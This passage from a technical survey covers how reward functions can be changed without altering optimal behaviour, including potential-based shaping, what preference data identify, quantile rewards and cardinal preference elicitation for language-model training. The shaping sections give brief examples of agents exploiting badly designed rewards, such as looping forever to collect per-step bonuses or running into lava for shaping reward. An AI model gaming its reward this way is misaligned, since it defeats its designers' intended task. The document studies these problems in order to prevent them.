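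The original proof assumed that the designer cannot rule out any transition between states. In practice they often can, for example when they know that a robot in a corridor cannot jump to another floor. Jenner and colleagues proved that the potential form is still the only safe one under a weaker condition. This condition requires only that whenever a state might lead to either of two next states, the agent might be able to choose between them by taking different actions.

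### Where the second view parts from the first

Potential-based shaping preserves both the best policy and the gaps in expected return between policies, because it lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states. For a fixed starting state, this shift is one of the positive affine changes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern view allows.

The two views disagree about changes that keep the best policy but reorder the others. Suppose a robot can take one of three routes, which pay 10, 5 and 0. If the rewards change to 10, 0 and 9, the first route is still the best. On the second view, nothing important has changed, but on the first view, the robot's preference between the other two routes has reversed. The reversal shows in the robot's behaviour if someone blocks the first route or if training fails to find it.

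Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe every change that the second view allows in a given environment. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one if and only if some function Ψ of states satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for all states and actions, with equality exactly when the action was optimal under the old reward. Ψ is the new optimal value function. In other words, the designer can give each state any value they like, set the rewards of the best actions to match those values, and then penalise every other action by any amount above zero. The sizes of mistakes, which potential-based shaping preserves exactly, are completely free. That is a weakness if, as Skalse and Abate argued, a reward should also rank the imperfect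 policies that training might produce.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a constant c to every reward in an endless discounted task raises every return by c/(1 − γ), which is 10c when γ = 0.9. This shift is a form of potential-based shaping where every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ).

When episodes can end, adding a constant to the reward at each step can keep an agent from finishing, as with the robot in the maze, but only if the constant is large enough. In the two-state example without a bonus, adding c to each step makes finishing at once worth 9 + 1.9c and looping forever worth 10c. The agent still finishes when c = 1, because 10.9 is more than 10, but it keeps looping when c = 2, because looping is then worth 20 and finishing only 12.8.

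A negative constant can make an agent quit early. Suppose the agent can also quit in s₁, which ends the episode and originally gives no reward. With c = −12, finishing is worth 9 − 22.8 = −13.8 and quitting is worth −12, so the agent quits immediately. In this example, any constant between −10 and about 1.1 leaves the best policy unchanged.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards generated by language models, warns of the same danger in bonuses that an agent can collect at every step. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still change which history the agent prefers.

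The designer can add a constant to the reward without changing the best policy by adding the rest of the shift when the episode ends. Suppose γ = 0.9 and every step before the last gets an extra 1. The last step should then get an extra 10, which is the discounted total of an extra 1 on that step and on every later step if the episode never ended. This raises the discounted return of every history by exactly 10, however long it lasts. It is the potential-based form of the shift, with a potential of 0 in the final state and −10 in every other state.

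The final potential has to be zero for other potential functions too, a condition that Marek Grześ stated explicitly in 2017. If the designer in the two-state example gave the goal a potential of −12, finishing would be worth 9 − 0.81 × 12 = −0.72, and the agent would prefer to loop for zero reward.

### Reward and punishment

In an endless discounted task, sign alone does not make rewards above zero and punishments below zero differ in kind, as a treat differs from an electric shock. An agent that receives 0 for good steps and −1 for bad ones has the same best policy as an agent that receives 100 for good steps and 99 for bad ones. An optimal agent would behave the same way under both schemes, even though we could call the first all punishment and the second all reward.

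When episodes can end, a reward of zero is meaningful because it is what the agent receives at each step after the end. An agent that expects a negative return from continuing would be better off stopping, if it could do so for a reward of zero. That choice depends on the whole future return, so the sign of a single step's reward is still uninformative. In the fourth row of the table, for example, the move that leads to the goal has a reward of −9. Potential-based shaping preserves the comparison between continuing and stopping because it lowers the value of both by Φ(s).

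### What behaviour and comparisons reveal about a reward

Someone who has to infer a reward from behaviour or judgements cannot detect any change to it that leaves their data the same. Skalse and colleagues worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward, assuming unlimited data from a single known environment. The table below ignores rewards for steps that the data could never include.

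| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the actions that a perfect agent might take | Everything except which actions are optimal |
| Behaviour of an agent that makes costly mistakes less often | Potential-based shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among the states it might lead to |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
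| Noisy comparisons of fragments of histories | Nothing |
| Choices between lotteries over whole histories | The unit, and potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole histories | At least as much as for lotteries; the full extent is unknown |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the unit; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of all rewards and keeps zero at zero |

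We can learn more from an agent that sometimes makes mistakes than from a perfect one. In the two-state example, a perfect agent at s₂ always goes on to the goal, so we learn only that turning back is worse. Suppose instead that the odds of choosing one action over another are e raised to the difference between their advantages. At s₂ that difference is 1.9, so the agent goes on to the goal about 6.7 times as often as it turns back, and from this ratio we can work out how much worse turning back is.

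Noise helps with comparisons for the same reason. Suppose three histories have returns of 0, 1 and 3. A judge who never errs would rank them in the same order if the returns were 0, 2 and 3. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model would prefer the second history to the first 73% of the time with the original returns and 88% of the time with the changed ones, so we can infer the difference in returns from the error rate.

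Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not carry the same information. The table also assumes that we know how noisy the judge is. Otherwise the unit would be undetermined too, because a very erratic judge of large differences can make the same choices as a more reliable judge of small ones.

The row on noisy comparisons of fragments assumes that judges consider only the reward earned in each fragment. If they can also compare a single step with no step at all, their choices fix the size and sign of that step's reward, which may seem to contradict the claim that one step's reward has no meaning alone. But a real judge who sees a robot step towards a door may prefer that fragment because of where the step leads. The choice then reflects more than the step's reward, and the mathematics behind this row does not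 apply.

In the standard setup for RLHF, with one response per episode, potential-based shaping can only subtract from the reward a number that depends on the prompt alone. Rafailov and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry scores leave the same kind of number undetermined.

Most of these gaps in our knowledge don't matter for finding the best policy in the same environment. The exception is noiseless comparisons. When outcomes depend on chance, an agent needs to know how much better one history is than another, and noiseless comparisons may not reveal this. Skalse and Abate's theorem about caution doesn't rule out this problem. Under its conditions, a complete ranking of histories determines the return up to a positive affine transformation, but the ranking must cover every conceivable sequence of states and actions, and a real environment may allow only a few of them.

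On the second view, whether two sets of rewards "mean the same" depends on where the agent will act. Suppose an action leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and the true reward is 4 for red and 0 for blue. A learner that knows only the average, 2, could equally settle on 0 for red and 4 for blue. Both rewards give the same best policy until the agent moves to a building where the action leads to the red room 90% of the time. The action is then worth 3.6 under the true reward but 0.4 under the learned one. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the data leave this kind of ambiguity, the learned reward for any action whose effects differ in the new environment could be almost anything.

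This also assumes that we have the right model of the person who supplies the data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone can get that model fully right, because the link between human preferences and behaviour is too complex for a simple model. For example, standard methods assume that people are indifferent to risk and discount the future at a constant rate, and experiments contradict both assumptions.

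### Before training reaches the best policy

The theorem is about which policy is best, and an agent may take a long time to find it or never find it at all. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what shaping does in the meantime for simple learners that keep a table of estimated action values. After each step, such a learner adjusts its estimate Q(s, a) in proportion to an error. With shaping, the error is

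$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a).$$

If we write Q̃ for Q + Φ, this becomes r + γ max Q̃(s′, a′) − Q̃(s, a), the ordinary error without shaping. A learner that starts with estimates of zero and receives shaping rewards therefore makes the same updates as one that starts with estimates of Φ(s) and receives none, so in this setting shaping rewards serve only as an initial guess about the value of each state.

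This means the zero point affects learning even where it doesn't affect the best policy. In an endless task with γ = 0.9, subtracting 1 from every reward is equivalent to starting all estimates 10 higher. Whatever the learner tries then falls short of its estimate, so it turns to actions it hasn't tried yet. Adding 1 has the opposite effect, and the learner may stick with the first reasonably good action it finds.

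*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the theory and describes the limits of this equivalence. The equivalence holds for rules that choose actions by comparing their values within a state, such as always taking the action with the highest value. It may not hold for rules that depend on the absolute level of the values, or for neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. Bahrpeyma cites 2025 experiments in which Henrik Müller and Daniel Kudenko made shaping more effective in deep reinforcement learning just by adding a constant to the potential, which in theory shifts all returns equally.

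Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested how much these limits matter. They trained neural-network agents to cross a 9 × 9 grid divided by a line of lava with a single gap, with ten training runs for each version of the reward. The agents saw only a small area around themselves. One version of the reward based the potential on the straight-line distance to the goal, and another based it on the shortest path around the lava.

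Both potentials give the same best policy, but only the shortest-path potential helped. The researchers measured learning by the area under the curve of success rates, which would be 1 for an agent that always succeeded from the start. When the agent could see 7 × 7 squares, the average was 0.84 with the shortest-path potential, 0.45 with the straight-line potential and 0.56 without shaping. The shortest-path potential's gain over no shaping was only just statistically significant, but it was clearer with a view of 5 × 5 squares, at 0.79 against 0.44. The researchers also tried a flat bonus for getting closer in a straight line, with no penalty for moving away, which had the same flaw as the bicycle reward. The agent did not learn to reach the goal in any of the 20 runs with this bonus, which covered this task and a similar one with a wall instead of lava.

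Safe shaping could also lead agents into lava early in training. The potentials were negative everywhere except in final states, including lava, where they had to be zero. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earned about 0.5 immediately under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. The shaping rewards add up to the same total over a whole episode either way, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training hasn't yet learned this. In the first 500,000 steps of training with the 7 × 7 view, 53% of episodes ended in lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 22.5% without shaping.

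On the task with a wall, all ten runs without shaping learned, but three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential and the smaller view got stuck in loops and never did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small positive reward agents received for each step, even for standing still. They reversed its sign by adding 1 to the potential, but two of ten runs still failed, so the cause remains unknown.

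### Bonuses that change or depend on actions

In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change during training. They showed that the sum still telescopes if each step subtracts the old potential of the state it leaves and adds the new potential of the state it reaches. Bahrpeyma warns that this can fail in agents that store past steps and learn from them again later. The terms no longer cancel if the software updates the potential of the state reached but not that of the state left. Updating both is valid shaping under the current potential, but the reward then changes slightly with each update.

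Other extensions cover curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. These bonuses usually lack the potential form and can change the best policy. In 2024, Grant Forbes and colleagues proposed a method that subtracts each bonus before the episode ends, increasing the amount subtracted to make up for discounting. The deduction of 3.33 for a bonus of 3 one step earlier is a simple case.

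In 2025, Forbes and colleagues went further with a method called ADOPS, in which the total bonus can depend on the agent's actions. It uses the agent's estimates of how good each action is for the original task. If an action is worse than the current policy's average, ADOPS lowers the bonus if necessary so that the action stays worse than average with bonuses included. Otherwise, it raises the bonus if necessary so that the action stays at least as good as average. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that requires long exploration, ADOPS kept the benefits of curiosity, while earlier corrections did not. This is consistent with Ng and colleagues' result, because ADOPS uses information about the particular environment. Its guarantee also assumes that training settles only on stable policies.

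Developers of language-model agents use potentials more loosely. *PGPO* (2026) estimates them from groups of attempts that pass through the same state, then uses the differences to decide which steps in a long task deserve credit. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats shaping only as a model of good credit for single proof steps, because the true value of a half-finished proof is unknown. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which studies agents that use websites, gives up the guarantee for a similar reason, arguing that exact shaping is rarely tractable when the true potentials are unknown.

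The guarantee does not depend on knowing the true values. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the order of policies stays the same whether or not the potential is correct, provided that final states have a potential of zero. A poor potential may make the agent learn more slowly or explore in the wrong places, but the best policy is still the one the designer wanted.

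## The view that the ranking is enough

On the third view, a reward only needs to put responses in the right order, and the sizes of the gaps between its numbers don't matter. A program that picks the best of several finished responses needs only their order, because it isn't choosing between gambles. An agent that does choose between gambles ranks them by their average utility, so squaring its utilities changes which ones it accepts.

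Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that developers of language models only need to know the reward up to a monotone transformation. Such a transformation may distort the predicted probability that a person prefers one response to another, but it doesn't change which response is best. They compare this to neural classifiers, which people happily use despite their overconfident probabilities, as long as the labels are accurate.

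### Keeping the best of several responses

The argument is strongest for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose the language model has five possible responses, all equally likely.

| Response | Score | Score cubed | Rank points | Chance that best-of-2 returns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 27 | 5 | 36% |
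| B | 2.5 | 15.6 | 4 | 28% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 20% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| E | −2 | −8 | 1 | 4% |

Cubing the scores increases the gap between A and B from 0.5 to 11.4, but A still wins whenever the model draws it. Best-of-2 returns A if at least one of its two independent draws is A, a chance of 1 − 0.8² = 36%. It returns B if neither draw is A and at least one is B, a chance of 0.8² − 0.6² = 28%. These chances depend on the scores only through their ranking, so the last column is the same for all three sets of numbers.

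Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model, one that ranks every pair of responses correctly, is optimal for best-of-N. Whichever N responses the language model draws, the reward model picks one with the highest true reward among them, so no other reward model can do better on average. The same paper shows that this result doesn't extend to policy-gradient training, where a perfectly accurate reward model can work poorly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also notes that ranking accuracy, the main measure in reward-model benchmarks, often correlates poorly with how well language models perform after RLHF.

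A ranking of five responses also doesn't show whether the best one is any good. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) objects that Bradley–Terry scores make it hard to set a threshold for acceptable responses because their zero point is arbitrary. The paper proposes ratings tied to the levels good, normal and bad. These levels are still ordinal, so a developer can set a threshold without knowing how far apart they are.

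### Learning the order from noisy labels

Sun and colleagues call their target order consistency. A learned reward r̂ has the same order as the true reward r if, for any two prompt–response pairs with different true rewards,

$$\big[\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big]\,\big[r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big] > 0.$$

The product is positive when both differences have the same sign. The condition holds for all pairs if and only if r̂ is a strictly increasing function of r. The two prompts may differ, so the definition also covers how a poem written for one prompt ranks against a proof written for another.

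Nobody observes the true reward, and human judges make mistakes. Sun and colleagues assume that a judge picks the better response at least half the time, and more often when the true gap in reward is larger. Their guarantee uses three small error terms, ε, δ and κ, with ε below 0.15. Suppose a learned ordering agrees with at least a fraction 1 − δε of the labels, and judges are right with probability at least √(1 − 3ε + ε²) + ε on all but a share κ of comparisons. They prove that the learned ordering then agrees with the true order on at least a fraction 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of comparisons.

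This guarantee is weak given how strict its conditions are. With ε = κ = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the model must agree with 99.5% of the labels, and judges must be right at least 97.3% of the time on 95% of comparisons, yet the model's guaranteed accuracy is only 65%. A simpler count raises this to about 94%. The model is right whenever the label is right and the model agrees with it, so its accuracy is at least the share of correct labels minus the share of labels it disagrees with.

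Both guarantees need very accurate labels. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) cites earlier findings that people often agree with each other less than 77% of the time on common language-model tasks. With labels that noisy, even a model that ranked every pair correctly would fail the 99.5% test, because it would disagree with every mistaken label.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a better reason to expect that developers can learn the order. It assumes only that the better response wins more than half of its comparisons with the worse one, and that the data cover every pair. Under these assumptions, it proves that fully minimising any of a broad class of loss functions gives a reward that ranks responses in the right order.

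Random labelling mistakes also distort gaps without changing the order. Suppose two pairs of responses have true gaps of 1 and 3, so that judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model choose the better response 73% and 95% of the time. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, these figures fall to 68% and 86%, and the fitted gaps shrink to 0.78 and 1.83. The second gap is now 2.4 times the first instead of 3 times, but the better response still wins most comparisons in both pairs.

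Nishimori and colleagues use loss functions that take advantage of this. If z is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, they require ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) to equal a constant K. Flipping a label changes z to −z, so if a share ε of labels flips at random, the average loss becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(z)] + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(-z)] = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(z)] + \varepsilon K.$$

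As long as ε is below one half, the reward function with the lowest loss on clean labels also has the lowest loss on noisy ones.

### A classifier instead of Bradley–Terry

If only the order matters, developers don't have to model comparisons. Sun and colleagues propose labelling each response 1 if it won its comparison and 0 if it lost, then training an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and that one response. The reward is the classifier's log-odds that the response wins.

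The classifier estimates the chance that a response beats a random opponent. If all responses face the same pool of opponents, this chance rises with the true score, so it puts the responses in the same order. The gaps between responses, however, depend on the pool. Suppose half the opponents score 0 and half score 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, responses that score 2, 3 and 4 then win 50%, 61% and 74% of their comparisons, which gives log-odds of 0, 0.45 and 1.05. The true scores are evenly spaced 1 apart, but the gaps in log-odds are 0.45 and 0.60.

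Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in over 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model replaced the human judges and also supplied the "true" reward. The classifiers generally picked better responses than the Bradley–Terry models, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose towards 38%. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. But the researchers tested every reward model by best-of-500 sampling, which depends only on the order of the rewards, so the experiments could not have shown any benefit from accurate gaps between them.

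### Replacing scores with quantiles

Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning still need numbers. They can get them from a ranking by replacing each score with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. Balashankar and colleagues call this the calibrated reward and count ties as half:

$$C(x,y) = P\big(r(x,z) < r(x,y)\big) + \tfrac12\,P\big(r(x,z) = r(x,y)\big), \qquad z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x).$$

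In their experiments, they estimated C from 100 reference responses per prompt. A response that scored higher than 90 of them would get a C of 0.9, even if all the scores were cubed. If there are no ties, the values of C for the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt.

This deliberately discards the original spread of scores. Suppose the reference model's answers to a trivia question score between 1 and 1.1, while its answers to a medical question score between −5 and 5. After the change, moving from the worst answer to the best raises the score by 1 on both questions. That is an improvement if the original spreads were accidents of training the reward model, but it loses information if the medical answers really did differ more in quality. Balashankar and colleagues see the raw scores as miscalibrated because the relation between score and rank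 varied across a sample of ten prompts.

The gaps between quantiles do have a definite meaning, because a model's average quantile is its win rate, the probability that one of its responses beats one from the reference model. A developer who wants the highest win rate should therefore use quantiles as rewards.

For other goals, different gaps work better. If users will see the best of N responses, the chance that they see a particular response y is

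$$N\,\pi(y \mid x)\,C_\pi(x,y)^{N-1},$$

where C_π is the quantile among the model's own responses. Any of the N draws can produce y, and the other N − 1 must all rank lower. With N = 4, a response at the 90th percentile is 4 × 0.9³ ≈ 2.9 times as likely to appear as in ordinary sampling, while a median response is half as likely. Low-ranking responses hardly matter in this setting, so Balashankar and colleagues used e^(10C) as the reward, which stretches the gaps near the top. This raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarisation, compared with the best existing method. To protect against attackers who try repeatedly until they get a harmful response, they stretched the gaps near the bottom instead. They ignored the reward model's own gaps, but the gaps they chose still affected the results.

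Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use quantiles to solve a computational problem. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty contains Z(x), the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's responses. Rare responses with very high scores dominate this average. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, a reasonable estimate takes about 10⁴⁰ samples. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z no longer needs estimating:

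$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big).$$

For β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203. The best policy therefore makes a response at the 90th percentile e⁹/2,203 ≈ 3.7 times as likely as the reference model does, and developers can train towards this target one response at a time. This policy approximates best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1, which here is best-of-11 and would make the same response about 3.8 times as likely. Another advantage is that β has the same effect whatever the unit of the original scores.

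Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the best policy. They compared their method with REBEL, which fits the differences between raw scores, on two language models and two chat datasets. Their method had a higher win rate in all four combinations after correction for response length, for example 50.6% against 46.3%. REBEL also trains on pairs instead of single responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding the differences. But on one dataset, their method got good results with a single reference response per prompt, even though the estimated quantile could then only be 0 or 1.

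### Training on ranks

Developers can leave the reward unchanged and apply the ranking to the advantages that weight each training update. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. For the five responses in the table, this gives advantages of 1.17, 0.89, 0.06, −0.50 and −1.61. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) replace these with evenly spaced values from 2 for the best response to −2 for the worst, here 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. They argue that reward models learn which response is better more reliably than how much better it is.

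Choi and colleagues trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on summarisation and chat. In the runs they plot, GOPO reached GRPO's final validation reward in fewer steps, and a language model acting as judge preferred its responses at most stages of training. However, some of the gain may come from GOPO's larger updates. With groups of eight, the size used in these experiments, its average squared advantage is about 1.7, compared with 1 in GRPO. GOPO's even spacing also treats the gaps between neighbouring responses as equal, although in the table A and B are only 0.5 apart and B and C are 1.5 apart.

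Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a learned reward r ranks all responses correctly, the best policy for r under a KL penalty has a higher expected true reward than the reference model, unless all responses are equally good. That policy weights each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), which is larger for better responses, so probability moves from worse responses to better ones.

How much the policy improves depends on the gaps between the learned rewards. Suppose β = 1 and three equally likely responses have true rewards of 10, 9 and 0, which average 6.3. Training on learned rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 raises the average true reward to 6.7, while training on 2, 1 and 0 raises it to 8.9.

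### When one choice covers many prompts

The argument that order is enough breaks down when a developer has to choose between whole models. Suppose the responses of two models to two prompts have these rewards:

| | First prompt | Second prompt | Total | Total after taking square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.26 |

Taking the square root of each reward changes which model has the higher total, from model 1 to model 2. Model 1 is still better on the first prompt and model 2 on the second. The order across prompts hasn't changed either, so the two sets of rewards are order-consistent even in Sun and colleagues' broad sense.

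The problem disappears if the developer can use model 1 for the first prompt and model 2 for the second. This combination earns 1 and 0.4, and it remains the best under any increasing transformation. In general, the ranking within each prompt is enough if the developer can choose the best response to each prompt independently of the others:

$$\max_\pi \sum_x r\big(x,\pi(x)\big) = \sum_x \max_y r(x,y).$$

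The developer could then even use a different increasing transformation for each prompt. Best-of-N sampling meets this condition, because it chooses separately for each prompt from responses the model has already written.

Training usually doesn't meet this condition. The same parameters produce the responses to every prompt, so an update that improves one response may make another worse. A KL penalty also stops the model from always giving the best response, so the developer has to trade off the probabilities of different responses even for a single prompt. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a general impossibility theorem based on the conflict between prompts, using two sets of preferences that rank the responses to each prompt the same way but weigh the prompts differently.

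Quantiles don't remove the problem, because they depend on the reference model. Suppose that on both prompts, the reference model's responses all score between 0 and 1, and 40% of them score below 0.4. Model 1 then has a win rate of 100% on the first prompt and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%, while model 2 has a win rate of 40%. If the developer switches to a weaker reference model, with 63% of its responses below 0.4, model 1 stays at 50% and model 2 rises to 63%.

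## The view that strength of preference must be measured

If a ranking of responses cannot settle which of two models is better, developers need more information. Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that developers have been collecting the wrong kind of data, and should ask people how much better a response is as well as which one is better.

Their main example has three prompts. On one, the first model gives sound medical advice and the second makes a dangerous error. On the other two, the second model writes slightly better prose. Labels that record only which response is better show two wins for the second model and one for the first. But if a developer values the medical correction at 100 and each improvement in style at 0.2, the first model is ahead by 99.6.

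Training often makes trade-offs like this. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it began.

### Two developers with the same labels

Whitfill and Slocum consider a developer who must choose a model from a feasible set, meaning the models that training could actually produce. The developer's preferences over whole models satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The data are pairs of responses, each labelled with the better response to the prompt. Their theorem is that no algorithm given only such data, however many pairs there are, outputs the most preferred feasible model for every feasible set and every possible preference.

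To prove it, suppose such an algorithm exists and the feasible set contains just two models, which differ on two prompts. Model 1 is better on a medical prompt and model 2 is better on a style prompt. One developer runs a health service and another runs a copy-editing service, and they value the improvements as follows.

| Developer | Value of model 1's advantage on the medical prompt | Value of model 2's advantage on the style prompt | Preferred model |
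|---|---|---|---|
| Health service | 3 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Copy-editing service | 1 | 3 | Model 2 |

The two developers agree on which response is better in every pair, so they supply identical labels, however many pairs they judge. The algorithm receives the same data and the same feasible set from both, so it must give both the same model. That model is wrong for one of them, which contradicts the assumption. Choosing at random doesn't help, because at least one developer would still get the wrong model at least half the time.

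The theorem also covers methods that take strength of preference from a reward model, if that model learned only from ordinal labels. It doesn't show how often training goes wrong in practice, and it depends on each label comparing two responses to the same prompt. If someone asked the developers whether they would rather fix the medical error or the prose, their answers would also be ordinal, but would distinguish the developers from each other. The usual labels don't compare improvements with one another, and numbers are one way to supply that comparison.

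### Which changes to the reward are harmless

Whitfill and Slocum show that a developer's preferences over models satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a reward r such that the developer always prefers the model with the higher total

$$U(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

The sum has no separate term for how often users send each prompt, so the reward has to include it. An error on a common question therefore lowers the reward more than the same error on a rare one.

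Two rewards r₁ and r₂ represent the same preferences if and only if

$$r_1(x,y) = a\, r_2(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0.$$

The constant b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, but the multiple a has to be the same for all of them.

The proof starts from the totals U₁ and U₂, which rank all models in the same order. Averaging two models' response probabilities averages their totals with the same weights, so a mixture of models works like a lottery. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern uniqueness result, U₁ = aU₂ + c, where a is positive. Next, take a model that always gives response y to prompt x, and change that response to y′. The change in U₁ must be a times the change in U₂:

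$$r_1(x,y') - r_1(x,y) = a\,\big[r_2(x,y') - r_2(x,y)\big].$$

So r₁ − a r₂ has the same value, b(x), for every response to the prompt. Conversely, adding b(x) to the rewards for a prompt raises every model's total equally, so it changes no preference.

In the medical example, adding 50 to the rewards of both medical responses would leave the gap at 100. Dividing only the medical rewards by 1,000 would shrink the gap to 0.1, and the second model would win by 0.3. A developer who cared only about the order within each prompt would see no difference between these two changes.

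### Can noisy choices reveal strength?

Bradley–Terry scores also leave one constant per prompt undetermined, so they would be good enough if the differences between them were right. Defenders of ordinary comparisons can therefore reply that people's inconsistency already reveals how strong their preferences are. If the two developers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the health developer picks the better medical response 95% of the time and the better style 73% of the time. The copy-editing developer's percentages are reversed, so repeated labels would tell the two apart. The proof rules this out by assuming that a developer's preferences fix every label.

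Whitfill and Slocum answer that choice frequencies may measure how obvious an improvement is instead of how much it matters. Nearly everyone would reject a response with a glaring spelling mistake in favour of the same response without it, and they would also reject dangerous medical advice. The Bradley–Terry model would therefore assign about the same reward gap to both improvements. Very large gaps are also hard to estimate from choices. At a gap of 10 the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and at a gap of 20 about once in 485 million, so no realistic dataset could distinguish the two gaps.

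Real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair. A single label doesn't determine the gap between the two rewards, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out that standard training then has to learn strength of preference entirely from how the reward model generalises between comparisons.

A perfect fit to the Bradley–Terry model wouldn't prove that the gaps between scores measure strength of preference. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that comparisons fit the model whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions. This happens, for example, when a developer takes every winner from a good generator and every loser from a bad one. The score of a response is then the logarithm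 of the ratio of its probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second. A response that the good generator writes 20% of the time and the bad one 5% of the time gets a score of log 4 ≈ 1.39, although nobody has judged how much better it is than any other response.

The reply is weaker still when labels come from many people. Suppose one person in ten prefers response A to B by 10, and the other nine prefer B by 1. If they all follow the Bradley–Terry model, A wins only 34% of comparisons, although people value it 0.1 more than B on average. A would also win 34% if everyone preferred B by 0.65. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that if each person gives only one comparison, no method can avoid losses of this kind. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and a person picks their favourite response over their least favourite 99.3% of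 the time, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average utility.

### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people what an improvement is worth in money. A rater picks the better of two responses and enters the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Five raters valued over 25,000 pairs this way, though some of the data measured value relative to a reference improvement set to 1 instead of in money. The raters reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response.

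If wᵢ is the price of moving from response yᵢ to yᵢ′, developers fit the reward by squared error:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_i \big(r(x_i,y_i') - r(x_i,y_i) - w_i\big)^2.$$

They then train the language model to maximise the average reward as usual. If the data cover every prompt and pair, and each price equals the true gap in reward, the fitted reward differs from the true one only by a constant for each prompt. The uniqueness result then implies that fully maximising the average fitted reward produces the most preferred feasible model.

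Squared error is lowest when the fitted gap equals the mean of the raters' answers, so if three raters would pay 0, 0 and 9 for the same improvement, the fitted gap is 3. Random errors therefore average out over many answers, but one very high answer can have a large effect.

Developers can also skip the reward model. Under a KL penalty, the best policy satisfies r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x), and the last term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. They can therefore train the language model directly to minimise

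$$\sum_i \left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_i' \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i' \mid x_i)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)} - w_i\right)^2.$$

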